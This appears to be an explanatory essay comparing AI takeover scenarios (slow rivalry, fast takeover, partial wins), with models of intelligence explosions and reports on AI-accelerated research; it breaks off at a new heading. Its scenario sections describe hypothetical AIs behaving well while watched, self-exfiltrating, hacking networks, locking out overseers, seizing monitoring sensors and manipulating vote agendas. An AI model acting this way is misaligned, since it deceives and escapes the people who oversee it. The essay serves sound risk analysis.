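# Slow AI Rivalry, Fast Takeover and Partial Wins: How the Scenarios Differ and What Response Each Calls For

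## The three scenarios and what separates them

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals people would not endorse make the most consequential decisions about the future. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) traces this worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 raised the possibility of machines dominating humanity, through Alan Turing to present-day writers such as Nick Bostrom. Most of the modern literature describes a sudden takeover. A smaller body of work describes slower ones, and a few writers have considered outcomes in which AI systems take over only part of what humans now control.

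An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. For instance, a system trained to raise a factory's reported earnings might learn to mislead the auditors. Misalignment matters for takeover because money, computing power and protection from being switched off help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal may well seek them. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. Researchers' guesses about its length range from months to decades.

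In a slow rivalry, AI displaces humans from work, decisions and power over years, without anyone seizing control. A freight company might let an AI system choose its suppliers, then its staff, then its strategy. Competitors that still require a manager's signature on every decision lose business, so they drop the requirement. Banks and ministries hand over their decisions too. Fifteen years later, people still vote and own shares, but the state depends on taxes from automated firms, and officials depend on advice they cannot check. No government could reverse the arrangement without wrecking its own economy.

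A fast takeover takes days to months. An AI company uses its models to build better models, and within a few weeks the newest one is far better than any person at hacking, planning and persuasion. Its goals differ from those its developers intended, but it behaves well while they can still stop it. Then it copies itself onto machines outside the company, breaks into military and communications networks, and locks out the people who might have shut it down.

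A partial win leaves AIs in lasting control of something important while humans keep real control of the rest. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, sketched one in 2019 in the comments on *What failure looks like*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In his scenario, AI systems with robot armies take over the United States and China, Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control, and both kinds of state survive side by side. Shulman could imagine this but did not expect it, because he thought most paths lead to an extreme in which people either use fairly trustworthy AI to repair the rest or lose nearly everything.

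"Slow rivalry", "fast takeover" and "partial win" are descriptive labels, not standard terms. The closest established idea to slow rivalry is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the abrupt takeovers described in earlier writing. Fast takeover is close to Kasirzadeh's "decisive" risk, an abrupt large-scale event. Her "accumulative" risk resembles slow rivalry for most of its course, but it ends when some trigger causes a society worn down by small harms to collapse, and no AI has to be in charge afterwards. Partial wins have no settled name. The closest is the "bounded" loss of control that *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) places between minor deviations and human extinction, although people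 can still contain a bounded event at great cost, whereas a partial win lasts.

### Three questions that "fast" and "slow" run together

How fast AI capability grows, how fast control changes hands, and how much control people permanently lose are separate questions. People who describe a scenario with a single word like "fast" tend to assume answers to all three, usually without argument.

The word "slow" adds to the confusion, because in debates about takeoff it often means smooth, with no sudden jumps. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time, since AI would be speeding up AI research throughout. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* offers a more useful distinction between "capabilities takeoff" (how quickly the systems improve) and "impact takeoff" (how quickly they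 change a particular part of the world). Deployment decisions and bottlenecks of every kind slow impact takeoff much more than capabilities takeoff.

Rapid growth in capability can come before a slow loss of control, as in the Flash Economy, a scenario the AI researcher Andrew Critch described in 2021. After one breakthrough, several AI systems become superintelligent within months and divide the world's industries among themselves. For a year life is wonderful, with free housing and food for a large share of humanity. Over the next year, people come to depend so heavily on the machine economy that any state that slows down falls behind, and the factories are too well defended to close. Much later, the systems use up the farmland and water that people need. The loss of control comes through dependence, without a coup, and takes much longer than the jump in capability.

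Gradual AI progress can also end in a sudden loss of control. In the second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, AI improves gradually and takes over more of the work of companies, police forces and armies. Some of these systems have learned to seek influence, and they behave well because good behaviour earns them more responsibility. Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating, and humans lose control after years in which little seemed wrong.

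In the same comments, Christiano conceded to Shulman that an onlooker might see only a short gap, perhaps about a year, between society losing its ability to steer events and robots taking over outright. A rivalry that lasts a year and ends in a seizure of power is hard to classify as either a slow rivalry or a fast takeover. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which may be right but leaves open how it would end.

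Losing control gradually would not guarantee that people could regain it, and a sudden takeover might still be reversible. Existing definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether reversible cases count. Stix and colleagues point out that the International AI Safety Report reserves the term for cases with no clear path back to control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require that.

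### The 2021 comparison of takeover stories

In 2021, the researchers Clarke and Martin compared seven AI takeover stories then in circulation. Their comparison predates ChatGPT, and some of its starting premises are dated, but it is still a good account of what each kind of story must assume. They sorted the stories by three variables: speed (whether capabilities jump far ahead of the past trend), whether one AI system takes over or many do, and the kind of misalignment.

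Misalignment comes in two kinds here. Outer misalignment means the training target itself was wrong. For example, developers reward a policing system for lower reported crime, and it learns to suppress the reports. Inner misalignment means the system ends up with a goal other than its training target, such as avoiding shutdown, even if the target was good.

| Story | Capability growth | One AI or many | Misalignment | In one line |
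|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One | Outer or inner | A single system becomes superintelligent in a world much like that of 2021 and overpowers everyone |
| Christiano's "whimper" | Gradual | Many | Outer | Systems chase what people can measure until human intentions no longer steer society |
| Christiano's "bang" | Gradual | Many | Inner | Influence-seeking systems behave well until humans could not recover from their failure |
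| Critch's Production Web | Gradual | Many | Outer | Automated companies trade with one another, maximise output and exhaust what people need to live |

The remaining three were the Flash Economy; a darker version of the "whimper" in which AI systems seize the sensors people use to check on them; and a story by Daniel Kokotajlo in which one AI pulls ahead of its rivals while growth is otherwise gradual. No one story was the clear favorite. In a survey from the same period, leading AI safety and governance researchers assumed that an AI catastrophe had occurred and estimated how likely each possible cause was. On average they gave 16% to brain-in-a-box stories, 18% to the "whimper" and 16% to the "bang". War and misuse together got 26%, and other causes got the rest.

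Production Web is the purest case of slow rivalry among the seven. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) starts the story with software that automates management. Companies that do not adopt it fall behind. The automated firms begin to deal mostly with one another, faster than banks or regulators can follow, and they sell people so many cheap goods that no court can find a harm to act on. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves, and the ending is the same each time. He argues that competitive pressure drives the process, whichever company or system carries out a given step.

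### What each kind of story has to assume

Clarke and Martin's main finding is that slow and fast stories rely on opposite hidden assumptions about competitive pressure and the ability to seize power. A slow story needs strong competitive pressure to explain why companies and governments keep deploying dangerous systems for years, often despite clear warnings. The systems need little ability to seize power because people hand it to them, and in Christiano's "whimper" they need almost none. In a fast story, competition may help explain why somebody built the system, but pressure to keep deploying it hardly matters because nobody has time to respond once it is running. The system would need an extraordinary ability to defeat all opposition from a weak starting position.

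This tendency has exceptions. Kokotajlo's story involves gradual growth but still requires an AI strong enough to beat other advanced AIs. The "bang" falls somewhere in between. Its systems turn on people, but from positions they already hold in the economy and the army, which is far easier than starting from nothing.

Clarke and Martin consider two conflicting precedents for whether the pressure in slow stories is believable. After 1945, governments did not use nuclear weapons in every war where these might have brought an advantage, which suggests that people can hold back from a technology they know to be catastrophic. But the world kept burning more fossil fuel after the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s. Which precedent fits AI better depends largely on how long the harm lags behind the profit and on who bears it. If the harm comes late and falls on everyone,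 the fossil fuel case looks closer.

Jedlička (2026) presses the objection further in *Why do we need social singularity*. He argues that gradual accounts, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Real societies organise, resist and fight over new technology. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that companies growing rich on AI will use the money to shape policy and public opinion, and so weaken the resistance before it forms. That explains why opposition might fail but does not show that it will. A slow rivalry interrupted by strikes, bans and political upheaval seems at least as plausible as a smooth one.

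Fast takeover scenarios assume that an AI could win starting from nothing. This is a demanding assumption, though somewhat less so than it used to be. The "brain in a box" scenario imagined a superintelligence arriving in a world with little other AI. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales notes that AI systems already trade stocks, drive cars and operate military drones. A newly powerful system could start from positions like these.

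The finding matters for policy because a response can target the assumption a scenario depends on. For a slow rivalry, the obvious aim is to weaken the competitive pressure with rules that bind all competitors at once, so that none of them loses its business by being cautious. Fixing individual systems will not be enough, because in Critch's view the process may continue even if a particular AI or company is aligned or shut down. Much of the work can also come after deployment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places it largely at that stage, in managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's basic needs are met. For a fast takeover, the aim is to keep any misaligned system from gaining the ability to seize power. That work has to be finished beforehand because there is no chance to correct mistakes later.

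Clarke and Martin thought the worst case in a slow rivalry is that quick fixes work on weaker AI systems, people gain confidence and hand over more, and the fixes then fail on stronger systems. Fixes that never worked would be less dangerous, because early accidents would pile up and might frighten people into stopping.

### What people could lose, and what they could keep

Bales derives three meanings of "losing control" from two notions of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Power to do things is the capacity to act, above all to build a good life. Domination, the first kind of loss, is subjection to another's illegitimate power, so a team that accepts its coach's authority is not dominated. Incapacitation is losing the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's say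 in where civilisation goes.

Power over others requires someone to be subject to it, but power to do things need not come at anyone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and the patients benefit too. AI systems could therefore become very powerful without humans becoming helpless. Bales thinks that whether they would leave people alone depends mostly on their goals. A system whose goal is to complete one task needs modest resources, while a system with an unlimited goal might try to acquire every resource there is. He considers the arguments for expecting unlimited goals speculative.

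His paper deals with AI systems that actively seize power, but the distinctions also fit a slow rivalry. Disenfranchisement comes early in such a rivalry, as people's say over the economy and the state shrinks. They may not notice, because they could keep good incomes and long lives, and with them most of their power to do things. Incapacitation would follow only if AI systems went on to outbid humans for land and energy.

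A fast takeover puts all of it at risk, though domination might be brief or never happen. Bales observes that an AI has reason to rule people only while it can use their labour or has cause to fear them. A much stronger system could ignore humans and take the resources they need to live, incapacitating them without ruling them.

In a partial win, people keep much of their power to act within the territory they hold. In Bales's example, humanity retains most of Earth while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy, either because they care a little about humans or because human weapons could do them too much damage if they attacked. Daily life could go on and even flourish, but this would still count as an AI takeover because humans would no longer make the largest decisions. In Shulman's patchwork of states, the loss would vary by country, with people in Japan still governing themselves while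 people in the United States and China lived at the discretion of machines.

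## What determines how fast AI pulls ahead

The classic fast takeover starts with an AI company whose models build better models. People can partly calculate how far and how fast this might go, but the answer depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion, a term that now refers to AI-driven research compressing years of AI progress into months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software (the algorithms, data and code behind AI). A company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of construction and manufacturing.

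### The loop, step by step

Suppose an AI company employs two thousand researchers, and its models write most of the code and run many of the experiments. The researchers can now try more ideas in a month than before. One idea lets the next model do the same work with half the computing power, so the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Another yields a model that can also design experiments, so the researchers hand over that task too. Both improvements enlarge the research workforce, which then finds the next improvements sooner.

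AI has already sped up AI development at Google on a small scale. AlphaEvolve, an agent built on the company's Gemini model, sped up one piece of the code that trains Gemini by 23%. According to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, this cut training time by about 1%. Any single piece of code accounts for only part of a training run, so speeding it up a lot can shorten the whole run only slightly.

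The loop would be much stronger once AI systems could do every part of AI research as well as experts. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could then do the work of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. The chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a researcher a day. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low. They assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

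### Whether progress speeds up or fades

A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because easy discoveries run out. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that computer hardware, farming and drug development all needed many more researchers over time to keep progressing at the same rate.

Whether the growing workforce can offset this difficulty depends on the returns to research effort, r. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort expands the automated workforce by more than the next doubling requires, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, the pace stays constant, and if r is below 1, it slows.

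Call the level of software S. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort, so effort is proportional to S. The growth rate of S then varies as

S^a, where a = λ(1 − 1/r).

Here λ measures how well research parallelises. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At lower values the gain is smaller, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The formula comes from a standard equation in the economics of innovation, dS/dt = c · E^λ · S^(1−β), in which E is research effort, c is a constant, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r equals λ/β. Replacing E with S makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β), and λ − β equals λ(1 − 1/r).

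If r = 1.5, λ = 1 and the starting growth rate is 1.8 a year, S initially doubles about every four and a half months. With these values, a is one third, so S has to grow a thousandfold before its growth rate rises tenfold. After t years the growth rate is 1.8/(1 − 0.6t), which reaches 18 after a year and a half. Two months later the formula gives an infinite growth rate, so it must have stopped being realistic by then.

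Small changes in r matter a great deal. With the same λ and the same starting rate, the formula gives:

| r | a | What happens to the pace | Growth in S by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | Halves after 5 years | About 500-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | Rises tenfold after 3 years | A millionfold |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | Rises tenfold after 1.5 years | A thousandfold |
| 1.9 | 0.47 | Rises tenfold after about 13 months | About 130-fold |

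The last column gives a reason to doubt explosions at low values of r. Software cannot improve forever on the same chips, so r must drop below 1 before software reaches its physical limits. Nobody knows how far off those limits are. If they allow less than a millionfold improvement, an r of 1.2 would never produce the tenfold pace.

In their supplementary material, Chan and colleagues do a similar calculation with averaged estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r about 1.4. Software improvements alone currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With r at 1.4, each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so after nine doublings, or 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

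That is close to the worked example, but this is partly a coincidence, because the higher λ offsets the lower r. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, although one would expect them to get in each other's way. Keeping r at 1.4 and setting λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23. On the other hand, both calculations start from today's pace, so they leave out any immediate jump when millions of automated researchers join a few thousand human ones.

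Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 by comparing past progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for the remaining subfield, so the last two include values at which progress would fade. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess.

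Estimates of r may be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some software advances pay off only at large scale, so some gains counted as software progress may have come from more chips, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the true r higher. Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

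### Frictions that r leaves out

The simple model handles diminishing returns through r and ignores everything else that could slow research down.

Computing power is probably the most serious omission, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues, drawing on work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, say a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not help, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But small experiments may be enough. Researchers already use very small models to predict the performance of large ones, and a larger research workforce might learn to do this better. The available data are not enough to settle the question.

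OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports an internal survey in which the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, but only 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but they suggest that computing power is harder to replace than staff.

Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have worked around this by letting models make many attempts and learn from those that a computer can verify as correct. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether the result improved. It works badly in biology, where cells and patients respond slowly. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce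 systems that are far better than people at programming but only modestly better at medicine.

Some research tasks are hard to automate. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. But agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the speed of progress would still depend on how quickly people finished the remaining tasks. Using a model that covers hardware as well as software, Tom Davidson and colleagues found in July 2026 that fast enough automation could in principle overcome this bottleneck. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or for how long.

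Training runs take time too, often three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Companies can keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient methods would shorten the runs. It is unclear how much either could speed up progress.

### The time around the loop

This last friction matters more than the simple model implies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the loop, from one AI system to its improved successor. In the simple formula, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of formula. For example, if the growth rate of S rises with the logarithm of S, progress outruns every exponential but never becomes infinite.

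A vertical rise is possible only if the generation time, the time each round of improvement takes, shrinks towards zero. If every round takes three months, there are only four rounds a year, so the level stays finite at every date even if each round brings a larger improvement than the last. Ord expects the most explosive period to end when the generation time can't shrink any further.

A minimum generation time would leave some weeks between models for testing, but each model could be far more capable than the last. Society would then lose the chance to learn from the mistakes of systems only slightly better than the ones it already understands.

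Ord also objects that much of this modelling is about efficiency, so it describes a growing number of AI workers of fixed ability. He calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

### More AI workers and better ones

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models improvements in capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of useful work that a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. The standard equation lets enough weak researchers replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the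 development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In the model, an explosion happens only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone let AI systems finish their own tasks ever more quickly, but the tasks only people can do still limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the automated workforce never grows. AI doesn't have to take over all of the research, as long as the human share keeps shrinking quickly enough.

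Each condition has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth of AI efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by the growth of research staff at the leading companies (about 2.4-fold), both on a logarithmic scale, and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, Tadepalli starts with the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli then removes the part due to more computing power and gets 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

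Across 200,000 random draws of plausible inputs, both figures exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are rough and come from past AI development. The model also leaves out the computing power that training and experiments need. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

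In this model, any acceleration that sustains itself counts as an explosion, however slow it is. With r at 1.07, λ at 1 and Tadepalli's rate of efficiency growth, the simple formula gives about 15 years for the pace to rise tenfold. An r slightly above the threshold of 1 would therefore change the world much less than the word "explosion" suggests.

### What the companies report

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. People supervised this work only at a high level. To make the estimate, Anthropic split its research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had taken it over. It published only the totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude leads the hard parts or the routine ones.

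The nonprofit METR tried to measure the pace of progress, which is different from the share of the work done by AI. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since that period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

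Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

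Anthropic staff using the strongest internal model gave a much higher figure: they thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR (2026) had cautioned in February that such self-reports can be quite unreliable. Even if the gain were real, overall progress might not speed up as much, because research also depends on chips. METR (2026) guessed in July that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough guess of about 5 times and disputes an earlier Anthropic estimate that implied something like 40.

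By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), gives some of the figures behind this finding. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. The share of code changes that staff handed entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. An internal index built on 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

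These findings conflict less than they seem to. Google's index rose by about 30%, close to the factor of 1.4 that METR found when it included every developer. Google could not rule out that the rise was due to chance, and its assessment also relied on a survey of 12 senior staff, which would easily miss a moderate speed-up. Anthropic may be further along, but its 26% and Google's 11.9% can't show this because they measure different things.

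Google's October report attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power. In late November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He gave no details and also credited bets made six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. The written report deserves more weight than his statement, though it doesn't cover models finished after it.

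None of these companies has yet tested r, because r describes what happens once AI does all the research. People still choose the directions and fix the failures, so a doubled pace today shows that AI is a very useful assistant. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains have not reached the level an explosion would need but are probably approaching it. A better estimate would require data on how companies split their spending among staff, experiments and automated research.

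### Capability and control

All of this evidence is about capability. Even with r well above 1, people could keep control if the new systems did what their developers intended, or if the developers could still stop them. An explosion also need not end in a sudden seizure of power, as Critch's Flash Economy illustrates. But a low r would not make people safe, because a slow rivalry requires only systems good enough to take over jobs and decisions.

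The pace of AI progress affects how long people have to react and how far ahead the leader gets. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of current progress. A company with that lead, or a misaligned system inside it, would still have to turn the lead into power over people. Chan and colleagues give reasons why the wider effects might lag behind: laboratory experiments take time, new technologies need supply chains for specialised materials, and AI may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything else.

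## How people lose influence in a slow rivalry

In a slow rivalry, people lose influence without anyone having to turn a research lead into power. AI systems do people's work more cheaply, and people lose the influence that came with it. Kulveit and colleagues built their account of gradual disempowerment on this point. Institutions serve people partly because votes, consumer choice and courts push them to, and partly because they cannot run without people. A factory owner needs workers, a treasury needs taxpayers, and a general needs soldiers who follow orders. The workers, taxpayers and soldiers can refuse, which gives them some influence even in a country without elections.

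AI could remove the need for people while leaving their formal rights untouched. A country might keep its elections and labour laws unchanged while its companies and officials have less and less reason to fear a strike or a tax revolt. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that institutions already pursue some aims that most people don't share, and that AI could help them do so more aggressively. For instance, a company that profits from addictive games could use AI to make them more addictive.

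### Economy, culture and state

People influence the economy as workers and as customers. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AI does most of the work, more of the spending comes from automated companies buying from one another, and production shifts towards what those companies need. Earlier machines moved people from one kind of work to another, but AI might take the new jobs as well. Dividends or government payments could keep people comfortable but would not restore their bargaining power, because they would still have no labour to withhold.

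A less familiar argument is that people could also lose influence over culture. Ideas, songs and religions have always needed people to spread them, so those that badly harmed the people spreading them had trouble lasting. AI systems can now produce, recommend and discuss ideas too. A political movement could grow because AI accounts repeat its slogans and AI-run feeds promote them, even if it leaves its followers poorer and lonelier. People might not object, partly because they would probably enjoy much of what AI made for them.

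Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to suppress the crowds joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government with automated soldiers would not face the danger of its troops joining a revolt.

Oil-rich countries are a rough precedent for a state that can do without its taxpayers. Many political scientists argue that rulers who live off oil revenue feel less pressure to answer to their citizens. Norway is the exception usually cited, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government has other income, at least for some decades. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the state didn't need its people for these roles either.

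### A smaller share of a larger economy

As an illustration, suppose that AI-run organisations produce 5% of a country's output and human-run ones produce 95%. AI-run output grows 20% a year and human-run output grows 2%. Human-run output starts out 19 times as large, and this ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.20/1.02 each year. The two reach parity after

ln(19) / ln(1.20/1.02) ≈ 18 years.

If AI-run output grows 100% a year instead, parity comes after about 4.4 years. With the slower rate, the shares develop like this:

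| Year | AI-run share of output | Human-run output (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100 |
| 10 | 21% | 122 |
| 18 | 50% | 143 |
| 36 | 95% | 204 |

Human-run output never falls. After a decade, people still run almost four fifths of the economy and are about a fifth richer than at the start, so many of them would see no reason to worry. By year 36, human-run output has doubled, but its share of the total has dropped from 95% to 5%.

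Real growth rates would not stay constant for 36 years, and AI would probably make the human-run part grow faster too. The example also tracks who runs production, not who owns it, so people who own shares in AI-run companies could become far richer than the table implies.

A falling share does no harm where the economy can make more of something, such as bread, but it matters when people and automated companies compete for things in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose people live only on what human-run organisations produce, and both sides spend the same fraction of their income on land. People would then hold 5% of the land in year 36, even though their income had doubled. Kulveit and colleagues call a loss of influence alone relative disempowerment and the loss of necessities absolute disempowerment. Bales makes a similar distinction between disenfranchisement and incapacitation. Kulveit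 and colleagues' warning about extinction depends on absolute disempowerment, since feeding and housing billions of people takes a large part of the world's resources.

Shares also matter for political power, and much earlier. If both parts of the economy pay tax at the same rate, the human-run part's share of government revenue falls from 95% to half by year 18. The government could by then survive a tax revolt that would once have brought it down.

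### How one loss leads to another

If people lost influence in only one area, they could use their influence in others to win it back. Unemployed workers can vote for higher taxes on automated companies, and citizens of a badly run state can stop work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state together, and that each loss would make the others harder to reverse.

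Imagine a country where AI has replaced most office workers. Their unions lose members and dues, so the parties they supported run weaker campaigns. The government depends on taxes from automated companies and hesitates to restrict them, especially if a neighbouring country would welcome them. Legislators ask AI advisers to draft the rules because the industry has become too complicated for their own staff. Many voters get their news from AI systems that the same companies run, or feel attached to AI companions that a strict law would take away.

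Anderson, Bengio and colleagues (2026) draw on political science and governance theory to describe a similar danger to democratic institutions. They argue that replacing human labour, thinking and participation weakens citizens' leverage in several areas at once.

The AI systems in this imaginary country do what their owners ask, so aligning each one would not prevent the outcome. The country could still end up pursuing aims that hardly anyone would endorse, such as the endless growth of automated companies. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but they think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

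### Three ways to lose a decision

Claims about influence are hard to test without a way to measure it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, propose a measure in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their model is built from decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to decide. On a five-person board that votes by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

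AI can change the coalitions in three ways. One is what Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement, in which people no longer have any part in the decision. For example, a bank that used to require two loan officers to approve a mortgage might let software approve it instead.

AI enfranchisement means that AIs join the deciding group. If the five-person board adds four AI members, a majority is now five out of nine, and there are 126 minimal coalitions. Only one of them consists entirely of humans, so although humans still hold most of the seats, they can win without AI support only if all five agree. If the four AIs always vote together, they need just one human ally.

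With agenda control, AIs don't vote but shape which options people get to vote on. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes this as the subtlest of the three because people never learn about the options an AI left out. Controlling the order of the votes can be enough to decide the result, even when every voter is human and votes freely, as a standard example from social choice theory shows. Three people choose between plans A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Majorities therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. An AI that wants plan A can hold the vote between B and C first, which B wins, and then put B against A, which A wins. A different order would have produced B or C.

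Moon and Boudreaux formally identify a possible end state of this erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Any group able to decide anything must then include every member of that coalition, so each member can block any decision they dislike, and people outside it can't decide anything on their own. A working democracy is far from this point because many different majorities can form.

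A military junta would also fit this definition, so the end state alone does not show whether people or AIs are in charge without knowing who belongs to the coalition. Moon and Boudreaux therefore propose tracking who is in the minimal coalitions, as well as the size of those coalitions and the distribution of decisive coalitions. This is easy for a board but much harder for a ministry, where a minister who signs every AI draft unread is still decisive on paper. A useful measure would therefore have to include behaviour, such as how often people overrule AI recommendations.

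Boudreaux's reasons why people could not later take power back are practical and don't come from the mathematics. The AIs would have to agree to return it, and removing them from thousands of institutions would cost a great deal. People might also have lost the skills to manage without them.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, models how such skills could disappear. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who work to understand their own situation also add a little to the shared knowledge, though they aren't rewarded for doing so. For example, a farmer who studies her soil learns things that her neighbours can use. If an AI agent tells her what to plant, she may do better this year, but she studies less. Once most farmers do the same, the shared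 knowledge shrinks. The model is theoretical, so it shows how knowledge could decline but not by how much.

### Small harms that end in collapse

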